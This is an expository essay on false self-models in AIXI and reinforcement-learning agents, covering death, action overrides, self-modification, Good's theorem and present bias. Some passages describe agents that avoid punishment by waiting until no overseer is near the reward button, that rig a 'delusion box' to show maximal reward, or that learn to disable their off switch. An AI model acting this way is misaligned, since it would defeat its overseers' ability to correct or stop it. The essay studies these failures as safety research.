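Xia, the invented defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, objects that some sequences do suggest an endless blank. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good guess is 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger answers that a robot's life doesn't count down like this, and that all its earlier blanks and punishments ended. He compares AIXI to a person who keeps getting burned or cut in strange ways while trying to make toast. The person has reason to expect another injury, but little reason to expect the universe to end if they try again.

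People know that anvils are deadly without having died, because they have seen others die and consider themselves the same kind of thing. AIXI can watch an identical robot being crushed, but its own percepts continue, and none of its hypotheses represents it as working the way the other robot does. This argument is weaker when AIXI has experienced partial damage. One commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagines a single AIXI that acts through machines in several cities. When the machine in New York is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or do anything there. After a few such losses, a program that predicts that AIXI can't see or act through a smashed machine is short and well tested, and AIXI can extend it to the last machine.

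The choice of *U* also affects which programs are short. A designer could pick a universal computer on which death takes few bits to describe, but this freedom is a problem for AIXI's defenders too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For instance, if the favoured programs predict a terrible punishment for any departure from one habit, AIXI may repeat that habit forever because testing this prediction looks too risky. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is "Pareto optimal" among all computable worlds, meaning no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Since even an agent that does nothing is optimal in this sense, AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't show that it would treat the anvil sensibly.

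### Teaching AIXI to be afraid

Designers could try to correct AIXI's behaviour without correcting its beliefs. Hutter suggests that a person could watch AIXI and control its reward with a button. When AIXI starts to lift the anvil, the person lowers the reward a little, then further as the anvil rises. If AIXI learns to expect less reward near anvils and volcanoes, it will keep away from them, whatever it believes about death.

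Bensinger doubts that this will work for dangers that give no warning. The trainer can punish AIXI for going anywhere near a cliff if its job is to cure cancer. But if its job is to rescue climbers, it has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement is fatal, so it can't learn by making one.

He adds that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly. If they overlook a danger, AIXI may correctly predict that nobody will press the button, and then it has no reason to be careful. It may also notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, wait until it is alone, and find that it can approach the cliff edge without being punished. And small punishments won't deter an agent that suspects there is a large reward at the bottom. To stop AIXI from going over the edge to find out, the expected punishment has to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn,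 and avoiding that punishment might then dominate everything AIXI does.

Xia's boldest proposal is to give AIXI a useful false self-model. Its designers would start it off in a simulated hell, so that it came to believe it had suffered before its body existed and would suffer again if its body were destroyed. Bensinger expects this belief to cause other errors. The shortest program that produces both ordinary physics and a hell may differ from ordinary physics in other ways, and AIXI would believe in those too. A fear strong enough to stop AIXI from ever testing the belief may also deter it from harmless and useful actions. If AIXI does test the belief, it may work out that humans once kept it in an unpleasant simulation, and that destroying its body with an anvil would not send it back there.

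How far a false belief would spread depends on which programs are shortest, and Bensinger gives no calculation. But his argument shows why designers can't simply add one helpful error to a system like AIXI. AIXI has only whole programs, each with its own account of everything, so there is no separate list of beliefs where designers could change one entry and leave the rest alone.

### What the mathematics shows about death

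Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI can represent death after all. A program may run on forever without printing its next percept, so the probabilities AIXI gives to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If it gives 60% to a light and 30% to darkness, 10% is missing. Writing *h* for the history so far, the missing part is

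$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

Martin and colleagues interpret *L* as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it dies after action *a*, because an agent that receives no percept can't act again. They prove that a reward-maximiser treats this kind of death the same as entering a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever. So the specialist was right that death can be modelled as one more observation with a fixed reward, and designers don't have to write the concept into the agent.

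Because the reward for death is fixed at 0, subtracting a constant from every other reward can make an agent seek death. Suppose an agent knows its world perfectly and can expect 0.4 points a step for 100 steps. Living is worth 40 and death is worth 0, so it avoids death. If 1 is subtracted from every reward it receives, the ranking of percepts stays the same, but living is now worth −60 and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. An ordinary reinforcement learner whose designers had included death as a state would still avoid it, because they would have subtracted 1 from that state's reward too. Over 100 steps, death would then be worth −100, compared with −60 for living.

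Martin and colleagues prove this in general. An agent that knows the true environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are all negative. The slipping robot loses a point at every step, so such an agent in its place would switch itself off, if it could, rather than accept −14 for the detour. Its beliefs about its own destruction would be accurate, but accurate beliefs don't by themselves make an agent want to avoid being destroyed.

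AIXI doesn't know the true environment and has to learn how dangerous it is. Suppose it starts out considering two worlds equally likely. They are identical except that AIXI has a 2.5% chance of dying at each step in one and no chance of dying in the other. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous world by 0.975. After 200 steps, AIXI gives that world a probability of only about 0.6%, even if it is the real one. Nothing AIXI observes could raise that probability, because only its own death would count against the safe world. If 10,000 copies of AIXI started out in the dangerous world, about 63 would still be running after 200 steps, and each would be almost sure that it was in the safe world.

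Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true chance is. The robot on the practice floor could log a slip and carry on, but AIXI can't record its own death. Survival is more likely in a safe world, so an evidentialist might defend AIXI's growing confidence that it is safe. But an agent that knew it could only ever see evidence of safety would have a reason to distrust its record, and AIXI lacks the kind of self-model needed to represent that reason.

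AIXI learns this only about the actions it takes. Suppose walking is always safe and jumping off a cliff is always fatal, and AIXI suspects this from the start. It never jumps, so it learns nothing about jumping and continues to suspect that a jump would be fatal. AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living, but not that it would survive every action it could take.

### When the wrong action comes out

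The specialist's example of the swapped arms works because AIXI remembers choosing the left arm and sees the right one move. Damage can also affect the choice itself. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. An ordinary AIXI would never learn to stay out of those rooms, because each time it would plan to go in and behave properly.

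Suppose a visit to the room earns 10 points if the robot works carefully and loses 30 if it lashes out. Radiation makes it lash out on half its visits, so the average is −10. If the damaged computer records lashing out as the chosen action, AIXI correctly learns that careful work earns 10 and lashing out loses 30. It therefore plans to work carefully and expects 10 points on every visit. Its only error is about what it will do in the room, which makes its estimate 20 points too high.

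This is the most serious problem for the view that predicting rewards is enough. AIXI predicts what will follow each action but not which action it will take, and an agent whose actions sometimes go wrong needs to predict both. Wyeth and Hutter therefore proposed a version of AIXI that works out at each step what it would have chosen in the past. It treats any difference between those choices and what it actually did as part of how the world behaves. This agent would learn that it tends to lash out in that room even when it plans to act carefully, and would stay away.

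The same change might solve the anvil problem. Engineers could tamper with the agent's chip in harmless ways and let it watch the results. The agent could infer from how small disturbances spoil its actions that a crushed chip would spoil them permanently. It still couldn't represent that the chip does its thinking, but it would have a reason to protect the chip.

### The agent that doubts its actions matter

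Paul Christiano argues in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that a machine built like AIXI might fail because it learned too much about itself. He imagines a computer in an indestructible box, connected to the world by one wire for input and one for output. The computer runs an approximation of AIXI, which tries to find the shortest program that explains its input. Two programs explain it perfectly:

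- In the control model, the agent's choices set the voltage on the output wire, and physics does the rest.
- In the physics model, the agent's choices have no effect. Physics determines everything, including what the computer does and so what voltage appears on the output wire.

The physics model is shorter than the control model because it doesn't have to specify where the output wire is or how the agent's choices affect it. Christiano supposes that this saves 10,000 bits, which makes the physics model 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. But it gives every action the same expected reward, so it can't guide the agent's choice. That leaves the choice to less probable programs in which actions do matter, and many of these are strange but shorter than the control model. In one, the agent's choices have no effect unless it outputs a particular string of 19 bits, which brings a huge reward. The agent tries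 that string, gets nothing, and moves on to the next. Christiano therefore expects the agent to behave erratically.

In the comments, critics answer that Hutter's programs receive the agent's actions as input, so they only have to explain the percepts. If the agent sees its arm move as it chose, a program can copy the movement from the input, which takes far fewer bits than simulating the computer that made the choice. Others argue that the strange programs cancel out, because for every program that rewards a certain string, another of about the same length punishes it. Christiano thinks such neat cancellation is very unlikely. Neither side has a proof, and intuitions about program length are a poor guide in a case like this.

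Christiano also describes how a real machine might escape the problem. It can easily check that the voltage on the wire matches its choices, but it can't simulate its own computer well enough to check the physics model in detail, so it may keep relying on the control model. He considers this fragile, because a sensor that showed the machine its own circuits might be enough to make it abandon that model. If he is right, the control model is a useful but false self-model. The agent acts sensibly while it believes that its choices come from outside physics, and goes wrong when it learns where they come from. It lacks a way to treat its choices as physical events that also affect what happens.

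### A game that AIXI*tl* can't win

Another objection applies even if the agent predicts its rewards correctly. In a simulated world of two cells, a robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The game lasts five steps, and Rob's score is the value of whatever the robots have in the left cell at the end. Omega will drop its cargo for Rob to take only if Rob has committed himself to dropping his own. Omega can't simulate Rob, so it reads the first eight registers of his computer. They must contain a short, simple program that will drop the $1 cargo and do nothing else that turn.

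A few lines of fixed code can win the $100, but AIXI*tl* can't, however long it trains, because it controls only the register that holds its next action. The other registers hold AIXI*tl* itself, and none of its actions can rewrite them.

One commenter blames the robot's wiring for the loss, because a robot that can't turn right will lose any game that requires a right turn, however intelligent its program is. Another suggests running AIXI*tl* as a program within a program, where it would output a complete new configuration for the robot. That configuration would run for a while and then restore AIXI*tl* from a backup, so Rob could show Omega the required registers. The game's defenders reply that if AIXI*tl* can overwrite its own program, it may no longer be AIXI*tl* after the first step, and the proofs about its behaviour no longer apply. The backup avoids this only as long as nothing in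 the world interferes with it.

Defenders of AIXI also point out that people would do no better. If a doctor offered treatment only to patients whose brain scans showed a certain pattern of neural firing, few people could produce that pattern at will. This makes the failure count less against AIXI, but an ideal agent might be expected to do better than people.

With the original wiring, AIXI*tl* can correctly learn that none of its actions will bring the $100, so the game doesn't show that its predictions are false. It is rational in the sense that it chooses well among its actions, but it fails Russell and Subramanian's standard of good design because another program on the same machine would earn 100 times as much.

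Wyeth discusses a milder game by Nate Soares, in which an agent can take one prize from a box or try to crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects heat from the agent's computer. Wyeth thinks an approximation of AIXI would learn to avoid the computation if it could choose what to compute, and that the test is unfair if it couldn't. But choosing what to compute is an action the agent takes on itself, and Hutter's original formula doesn't include such actions.

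### Choosing one's own observations

If predicting and obtaining reward is all that counts, an agent may do best by falsifying its own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau give AIXI-like agents a "delusion box" that can rewrite observations before the agents receive them. A reward-maximiser's reward is part of what it observes, so the agent can program the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step.

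A reward-maximising agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box works. Ring and Orseau show that an agent expecting an average reward of *r̄* without the box will use it by the time its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − *r̄*). For an agent that expects 0.5, this threshold is about 67%. An agent rewarded for correct predictions also uses the box, to make its observations easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it hides the part of the world the agent could still learn about.

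The reward-maximiser can set its own reward without deceiving itself, since it can leave the rest of its observations alone and know that it set the reward. Its predictions are correct and its reward is as high as it can be, so it is fully rational by the standard of prediction, although it no longer does what its designers wanted. It also has less use for most facts about itself. But if it can be destroyed, it needs to know what could damage its program or its box, and an ordinary AIXI has trouble representing facts of that kind.

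### Putting the agent's actions among its predictions

An obvious repair is to make AIXI predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter studied this version, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the whole history of alternating actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that would produce all of it. Joint AIXI therefore treats each action as evidence about the world, because programs that predicted the action gain weight.

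Wyeth and Hutter used a very simple test, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level below 100%. If that probability were 90% on just 100 steps, joint AIXI would give the whole sequence of correct rewards a probability below 0.003%, and in the long run that probability goes to zero. The original AIXI doesn't have this problem, because one of its programs copies the action it receives as the reward. If that program were 10 bits long, AIXI would never give the whole sequence of correct rewards a probability below 1 in 1,024, however many steps there were.

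The difference is that a program in joint AIXI's list also has to account for the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions to make learning as hard as possible, and no computer program could generate the action sequences that cause the failure. They assume this because joint AIXI's own actions come from a calculation that none of its hypotheses can reproduce, so the usual learning guarantees don't cover them. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would choose such a sequence itself. It might behave well in every reasonable world, but nobody has proved that either.

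A small change called normalisation, which rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%, gives a better result. Suppose joint AIXI gives 60% to the correct reward and 2% to the wrong one, leaving 38% unassigned. Dividing both figures by their sum raises the correct one to about 97%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with normalisation, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic world, whatever actions the adversary picks. They doubt that the result extends to worlds that involve chance, such as one where a robot slips 2.5% of the time, but the question is open. They also have not proved that it learns quickly. Other versions address the problem more directly. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy. Reflective oracles can also place an AIXI-like agent among its own hypotheses.

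If Martin and colleagues are right about what the missing probability means, the 38% that normalisation removes is the agent's estimate of the chance that no further percept will come. A joint AIXI with this correction can learn that its reward copies its action, but it can no longer represent its own death as an end to its percepts. It would have to learn about death as the specialist proposed, as a blank observation that never changes, and Bensinger's objection about simplicity would apply again.

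## When errors about oneself raise or lower reward

AIXI loses reward in the irradiated room because it wrongly expects to carry out its own plans. Not every mistake of this kind lowers reward, and a few raise it. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 helps tell these cases apart. Good proved that an ideal agent never expects to lose by collecting free information, including information about itself, before it acts.

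### Good's theorem

Suppose a robot is 60% confident that its grip is strong enough to lift a crate. It gains 10 points if it lifts the crate, loses 10 if it drops it, and gets nothing if it leaves the crate alone. With no further information, it should lift, and it expects 2 points. Now suppose it can first run a free test of its grip. If the test is always right, the robot lifts only when its grip is strong, and it expects 6 points. If the test is right 80% of the time, the robot should still go by the result, and it expects 4. If the test is right only 55% of the time, the robot should lift even after a bad result, so it still expects 2 points, no worse than without the test.

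Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the general proof. Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the reward the agent expects from action *j* if the test gives result *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result. An agent that skips the test has to pick one action for all results, while an agent that takes it can pick the best action for each. The theorem follows from

$$\sum_k \max_j\, g(k,j)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

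Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. If a government picks the best tax regime for each US state separately, total income can't be lower than under the best single regime for the whole country. Similarly, choosing before seeing the result has the same expected value as choosing after only if one action is best whatever the result.

Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this idea in the 1920s, before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

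The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The information costs nothing, whether in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Getting it doesn't change the facts that the reward depends on, or what each action would do.
- The agent will draw the right conclusion and then choose the best action, and it knows this in advance.
- The agent can tell what it has learned.
- Nobody has set the rewards by predicting what the agent would do.
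- The agent's beliefs are exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs.

Skyrms illustrates two of these with stories. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it. The information is correct, but getting it has used up the match. In the other story, a prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has good reason to avoid the experiment.

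An agent that knows the true probabilities and uses them to pick the best action will get at least as much reward on average as one that uses any other probabilities. So, luck aside, a false belief about oneself can lead to more reward than an accurate one only if one of these assumptions fails. Even then, the false belief may not increase reward.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which an agent can't tell what it has learned. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and a quick look locates the hand only to within one position either way. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that the hand is at an odd position or a bet that it is at an even one, and a winning bet pays $1. Without looking, you think each bet has an even chance, so you decline both. If you look when the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three positions are even, so you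 bet on even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is, so a free look always loses you 60 cents.

You could avoid the loss if you knew exactly what you had learned from looking, because only a hand at 53 leaves just 52, 53 and 54 open. Some philosophers think an agent can always tell what its evidence is, which would make this case impossible. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious when perception is inexact, and that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on such a claim.

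They don't conclude that an agent must know its own beliefs to choose rationally. In an old example, a dog chasing its prey comes to three paths, smells nothing on two of them and takes the third. The dog chooses well given what it believes, though it doesn't know that it has beliefs.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* includes a case where a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and puts $1 in that box. If you simply choose, you get the dollar. If you first read a 90% reliable note about where the money is, you will follow it and expect only 90 cents. You therefore do better by staying uninformed, which doesn't require a false belief.

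### Ignoring one's own exploration

A learning agent has to try actions that don't look best, in case they are better than it thinks. If it ignores this exploration when it estimates future reward, it is wrong about what it will do. The *Q-Learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook shows the effect of this error with the original cliff-walking exercise.

The agent crosses a grid from one end of the bottom row to the other, with a cliff in between. The rewards are like the slipping robot's, but a fall sends the agent back to the start instead of ending the run, according to O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*. In the version in *Numerical Computing with Python*, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, and the agent explores on 10% of its moves by picking one of four directions at random. An agent walking along the edge therefore steps off it on 2.5%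 of its moves, the same rate at which the slipping robot falls.

The exercise compares two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both store an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move the agent sees a reward *r* and a new state *s*′, and shifts its old estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+Q(s',a')$$

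Q-learning computes its target using the next action that currently looks best, while Sarsa uses *a*′, the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning therefore values each move as if the agent would never explore again afterwards.

The Q-learner learns the path along the edge, which takes 13 moves and would score −13 without exploration. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 moves if it follows the top row. While both agents keep exploring, the Q-learner falls about once every three runs. With these settings, the average score works out to about −50 a run for the edge path and about −22 for the top row. The study notes *SARSA vs Q-Learning* (2025) give a range of −30 to −50 for the edge path.

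The Q-learner's estimates describe the cliff correctly, and they would be right for an agent that never explored. If a designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, both methods end up on the edge path. A designer who plans to train an agent in simulation and then switch exploration off may prefer Q-learning, since falls there do no damage and the agent finishes with the better route. The same error lowers the total reward of an agent that has to earn its reward while it learns.

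### When something overrides the agent's actions

Exploration is part of the agent's own program, but what an agent does can also change because a supervisor steps in, a motor wears out, or engineers introduce errors when they compress the program to fit on a smaller chip. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines which learning methods take such changes into account.

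In one test, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and can pick up a bottle of whisky on the way. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's moves are random, and these mostly take it away from the goal. Suppose the whisky is worth 5 points, each move loses 1 point, and the rest of the trip takes 6 moves without the whisky and 30 with it. The agent then ends up 19 points worse off if it drinks than if it doesn't.

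Langlois and Everitt trained four kinds of agent for 100 million steps each. The Q-learner drank the whisky, and so did a Sarsa agent whose target used the action its policy would have chosen. A Sarsa agent whose target used the action that actually happened did not drink it. Neither did the fourth agent, which used evolution strategies, a method that tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward.

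The Q-learner makes the same mistake as AIXI in the irradiated room. It can learn exactly where each move leads, but it values the state after the whisky as if it will still make the moves it chooses. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning settles on the best policy for a world without overrides, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. With the figures above, it would keep treating the whisky as a gain of 5 points however often it drank.

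The remedy also resembles the one Wyeth and Hutter proposed for AIXI. If the agent records the action it meant to take rather than the one it took, drunken stumbling becomes part of how the world responds to its choices, and Q-learning can learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the override depends on the action the agent chose at that moment. It doesn't work if, for instance, a supervisor inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to step in.

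Designers sometimes want an agent to make this mistake. In another test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. The two agents that avoided the whisky learned to disable the switch, and the two that drank it did not. An agent that leaves interruptions out of its estimates of future reward has no reason to prevent them, so it earns less reward but is easier to control.

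### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own program can thoroughly change its later behaviour. In 2016, Everitt and others distinguished three ways such an agent might judge a change to itself. For example, a cleaning robot might get one point for every step it spends cleaning and have 100 steps left. It could save battery power worth 2 points by deleting its cleaning routine.

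A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees how the change would affect what it does. It expects 2 points from deleting the routine and 100 from keeping it, so it keeps it. An *ignorant* agent also uses its present goals, but it assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now even after changing its program. It deletes the routine expecting 102 points and gets 2. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the goals it would have then. It would replace its goal of cleaning with a goal of standing still, because its later self would be perfectly satisfied.

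Only the ignorant agent has a false self-model. The hedonistic agent may predict its own future behaviour correctly and still stop cleaning, because it judges the result by the wrong standard. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has proposed agents that learn a model of themselves along with their model of the world, which is one way to avoid the ignorant agent's mistake.

Everitt and others proved that the ability to rewrite itself does a realistic agent no harm, but they assumed that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption. They considered an agent that may pick any action whose value is within a small amount ε of the best. The agent also discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. In the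 worst case, the amount it can lose after *t* steps is

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If the agent can earn at most 1 point a step and γ is 0.9, its total discounted reward is at most 10. With ε at 0.01, it can lose 0.01 points at the first step, about 0.1 at the 23rd, about 1 at the 45th, and all 10 by the 67th. The possible loss grows because of discounting. At the first step, a loss of one point 44 steps away counts as less than 0.01, so the agent may accept a change to its program that will cause this loss. By the time the loss is close enough to count for more, the agent has already made the change.

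An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment is in less danger. With a 1% error in its beliefs and the same γ, the bound on its loss is about 1.7 points, which is higher at first but never grows. Such an agent never makes a change it believes is bad, and its beliefs are nearly correct. The result doesn't apply to the ignorant robot, because Tětek and colleagues assume that their agents foresee what their rewritten selves will do.

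These are worst cases, and they assume the agent can change anything about itself at any time. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast. But the comparison suggests that careless choices about an agent's own program can do more lasting damage than small errors about the world.

### When confidence improves performance

The errors described so far lower reward, except the Q-learner's, which can help once exploration ends. A false belief can raise reward directly if holding it changes the agent's chance of success. For example, a walking robot might shorten its stride whenever it expects to fall, and the shorter stride might make the robot less stable. Good's theorem doesn't apply to such a robot, because learning about its chance of falling changes that chance.

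Let *c* be the chance of success that an agent believes it has, and suppose that its real chance is

$$s(c)=0.3+0.5c$$

The agent's belief is accurate only at *c* = 0.6, where it equals the chance of success that it produces. An agent that is certain of success actually succeeds with probability 0.8, so it is overconfident but more likely to succeed than the accurate agent.

Now suppose success adds 1 to the agent's reward and each attempt subtracts 0.7. The accurate agent expects to lose 0.1 by trying, so it declines and gets nothing. The certain agent tries and gains 0.1 on average. If each attempt subtracts 0.9 instead, both agents make the same choices, but the certain agent now loses 0.1 on average.

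Correcting the certain agent is difficult because its chance depends on its confidence. If someone correctly tells it that its chance is 0.8, its confidence falls to 0.8 and its chance falls to 0.7. If they then tell it 0.7, its chance falls to 0.65. The corrections stop only when its confidence and its chance are both 0.6.

Compte and Postlewaite's *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (2004) presents a model of this kind, in which a lawyer takes on a series of cases. The lawyer argues better when confident, and confidence depends on how often the lawyer remembers winning. After some defeats, the lawyer blames unusual circumstances and doesn't count the case. With the formula above, a lawyer who leaves out half of all defeats would eventually expect to win about 84% of cases and actually win about 72%, while a lawyer with a perfect memory would expect to win 60% and win 60%.

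They prove that if confidence helps performance at all, a little overconfidence raises the agent's long-run reward. A slightly overconfident agent makes bad decisions only in the few cases where the cost of an attempt is just above its real chance of success, and it loses little in each. Meanwhile, the added confidence improves its performance in every case it takes on. Larger errors can lower reward substantially. The following table assumes that the cost of an attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and varies how strongly confidence affects success.

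| Real chance of success | Average gain with the accurate belief (0.6) | Most profitable belief, and its average gain | Average gain if certain of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.5*c* | 0.18 | 1, gaining 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 + 0.25*c* | 0.18 | 0.9, gaining 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.54 + 0.1*c* | 0.18 | 0.675, gaining 0.18 | 0.14 |

When confidence has only a weak effect, as in the last row, the best error barely raises the reward, and certainty lowers it by more than a fifth.

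Compte and Postlewaite support their assumptions with studies of people. In one, white men who were good at mathematics did worse on a test after hearing that Asian students outperform white students in the subject. In another, a survey of US magistrate judges, nearly 90% believed that higher courts overturned their decisions less often than those of the average judge. Whether confidence affects a machine depends on how its designers built it, so we can't infer the answer from either finding.

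They also ask whether a rational agent can fool itself. Someone who sets their watch ahead to avoid being late will soon learn to subtract the extra minutes. The lawyer's errors are harder to notice because nobody chose them and it is often unclear why a case failed. If a full correction would also damage confidence, even a lawyer who knows about the bias does best to correct for slightly less than all of it.

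A machine might not need to be wrong when it decides what to attempt. Suppose the part of the program that controls the agent's performance uses 1 as the chance of success, while the part that decides whether to try uses the real chance, 0.8. The agent then accepts a cost of 0.7 and declines a cost of 0.9. Its average net reward over all costs is 0.32, compared with 0.30 for an agent that is certain throughout. Compte and Postlewaite note that people would benefit from holding two conflicting beliefs like this, if they could. If the high figure is only a setting that makes the robot take longer strides, it may not count as a belief.

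### Errors that offset another flaw

A false belief can also raise reward by offsetting a flaw in how the agent chooses. Compte and Postlewaite mention an agent that lacks willpower and makes an attempt only when its believed chance of success is well above the cost. Suppose a success is worth 1, the agent's real chance is 0.6, and confidence has no effect on performance. Suppose also that the agent requires a believed chance at least 1.2 times the cost. With an accurate belief, it turns down every attempt that costs more than 0.5, including profitable ones that cost less than 0.6. If it believes its chance is 0.72, it accepts attempts that cost up to 0.6 and turns down the rest, which maximises its expected reward.

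O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* studies people with *present bias*, who give extra weight to whatever happens now. In its examples, a reward or cost counts in full this week but only half as much in any later week. A *sophisticated* agent knows that it will have the same bias next week. A *naive* agent believes that it will be free of the bias from next week on, so it has a false belief about its own future choices.

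Suppose the agent can see one film in the next four weeks, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 points in that order. An agent without present bias waits for the last film and gets 13.

The naive agent also plans to wait for the film worth 13. It counts that film as 6.5, which beats the 3 on offer in the first week and the 5 in the second. But the third week's film counts as 8, which beats 6.5, so the agent sees it and gets 8 points.

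The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. It knows that it would give in during the third week, so in the second week it would take 5 now over 8 later, which counts as 4. In the first week, it is therefore choosing between 3 now and 5 later, which counts as 2.5, so it takes the 3.

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's other example, the agent has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film, so the same numbers become losses. An agent without present bias writes the report at once and loses 3. The naive agent puts it off in the first week because a loss of 5 next week counts as only 2.5. It delays again in the second and third weeks for the same reason, so it misses the best film and loses 13. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would put off the report in the third week and lose 13. In the second week, that later loss counts as 6.5, which is worse than losing 5 now,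 so it would write the report then. Knowing this, it takes the first week off and loses 5.

| Agent | Reward gained from the film | Cost paid for the report |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 13 | 3 |
| Present-biased and sophisticated | 3 | 5 |
| Present-biased and naive | 8 | 13 |

The naive agent's false belief makes waiting look more attractive. This helps with the film, where present bias makes the agent wait too little, but makes things worse with the report, where present bias already makes it wait too long.

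These differences can be large even when the bias is slight. Suppose later weeks count at 90% instead of half, and a reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% a week for 25 weeks. The sophisticated agent takes 1 in the first week, since next week's 1.1 counts as only 0.99. The naive agent waits until the 24th week and gets about 8.95, close to the maximum of 9.85. If the numbers are losses instead of rewards, the sophisticated agent loses 1 and the naive one loses 9.85.

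O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when penalties come first and rewards later, the sophisticated agent always does at least as well as the naive one. When rewards come first, either can do better. Suppose an agent that gives later points half weight can take 2 points in the first week, 10 in the second or 5 in the third, but taking the 10 brings a later penalty of 14. The naive agent skips the first week because it expects to wait for the 5. In the second week, it values the 10 points at 10 − 7 = 3 and the 5 at only 2.5, so it takes the 10 and ends up with −4. The sophisticated agent predicts this and takes the 2 points in the first week.

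There is no obvious way to measure the welfare of people whose preferences change from week to week. O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly use the long-run view, which counts all weeks equally. For a reward-maximiser, the measure is simply the agent's total reward. But an agent with present bias does not try to maximise that total, which is why a false belief can increase it.

The sophisticated agent's poor result also depends on its having no way to commit itself. If it could buy a non-refundable ticket in the first week for the last film, it would do so, because it values a later reward of 13 at 6.5 and the film showing that week at 3. It would then get the full 13. The naive agent would see no need for the ticket and would still get 8. Designers could also remove the bias by making the agent discount by the same factor for every step of delay. The agent's preferences would then not conflict with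 those of its later self, and an accurate belief about its future choices would not lower its reward.

### Models that leave things out

Good's theorem applies only when getting and using information takes no resources. An agent usually needs resources to know itself accurately, because it has to measure its body, store the results and take them into account when it plans. Suppose the robot with the crate can choose between a test that is right 80% of the time and has no penalty, and a perfect test with a 3-point penalty. It expects 4 points with the first test and 3 with the perfect one (6 minus the penalty), so it does better to remain less certain about its grip.

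Sometimes greater precision wouldn't raise reward, even if it took no effort to get. Skyrms's proof shows that information has no value if the same action is best whatever the result. If the crate needs a grip of 60 newtons, the robot only has to know whether its grip is at least that strong. Measuring the force to the nearest newton wouldn't change its choice. Similarly, the slipping robot took the same route whether it put its chance of falling at 1% or 20%.

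A record such as "below 60 newtons" is coarse but can be correct. Some planners need a single number, however, so a designer might store 50 for every grip below 60 newtons and 70 for every grip above it. A robot with a grip of 45 newtons then has a false figure for its own strength but still makes the right choice about the crate every time.

A less detailed self-model reduces the number of cases an agent has to plan for, and the reduction grows quickly when many features interact. A robot with ten joints, each of which can be in any of 100 conditions, has 10²⁰ possible combinations to plan for. If its choices depend only on whether each joint works, it has only 1,024 combinations to plan for.

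How coarse the model can be depends on the choices the agent will face. For crates that need 60, 75 and 90 newtons, the robot needs four grades of strength instead of two. Other tasks need information that no grading for single crates would supply. Suppose two robots can lift a 75-newton crate together if their grips add up to at least 75. Two robots with 40-newton grips can lift it and two with 30-newton grips can't, but all four have the same entry, "below 60".

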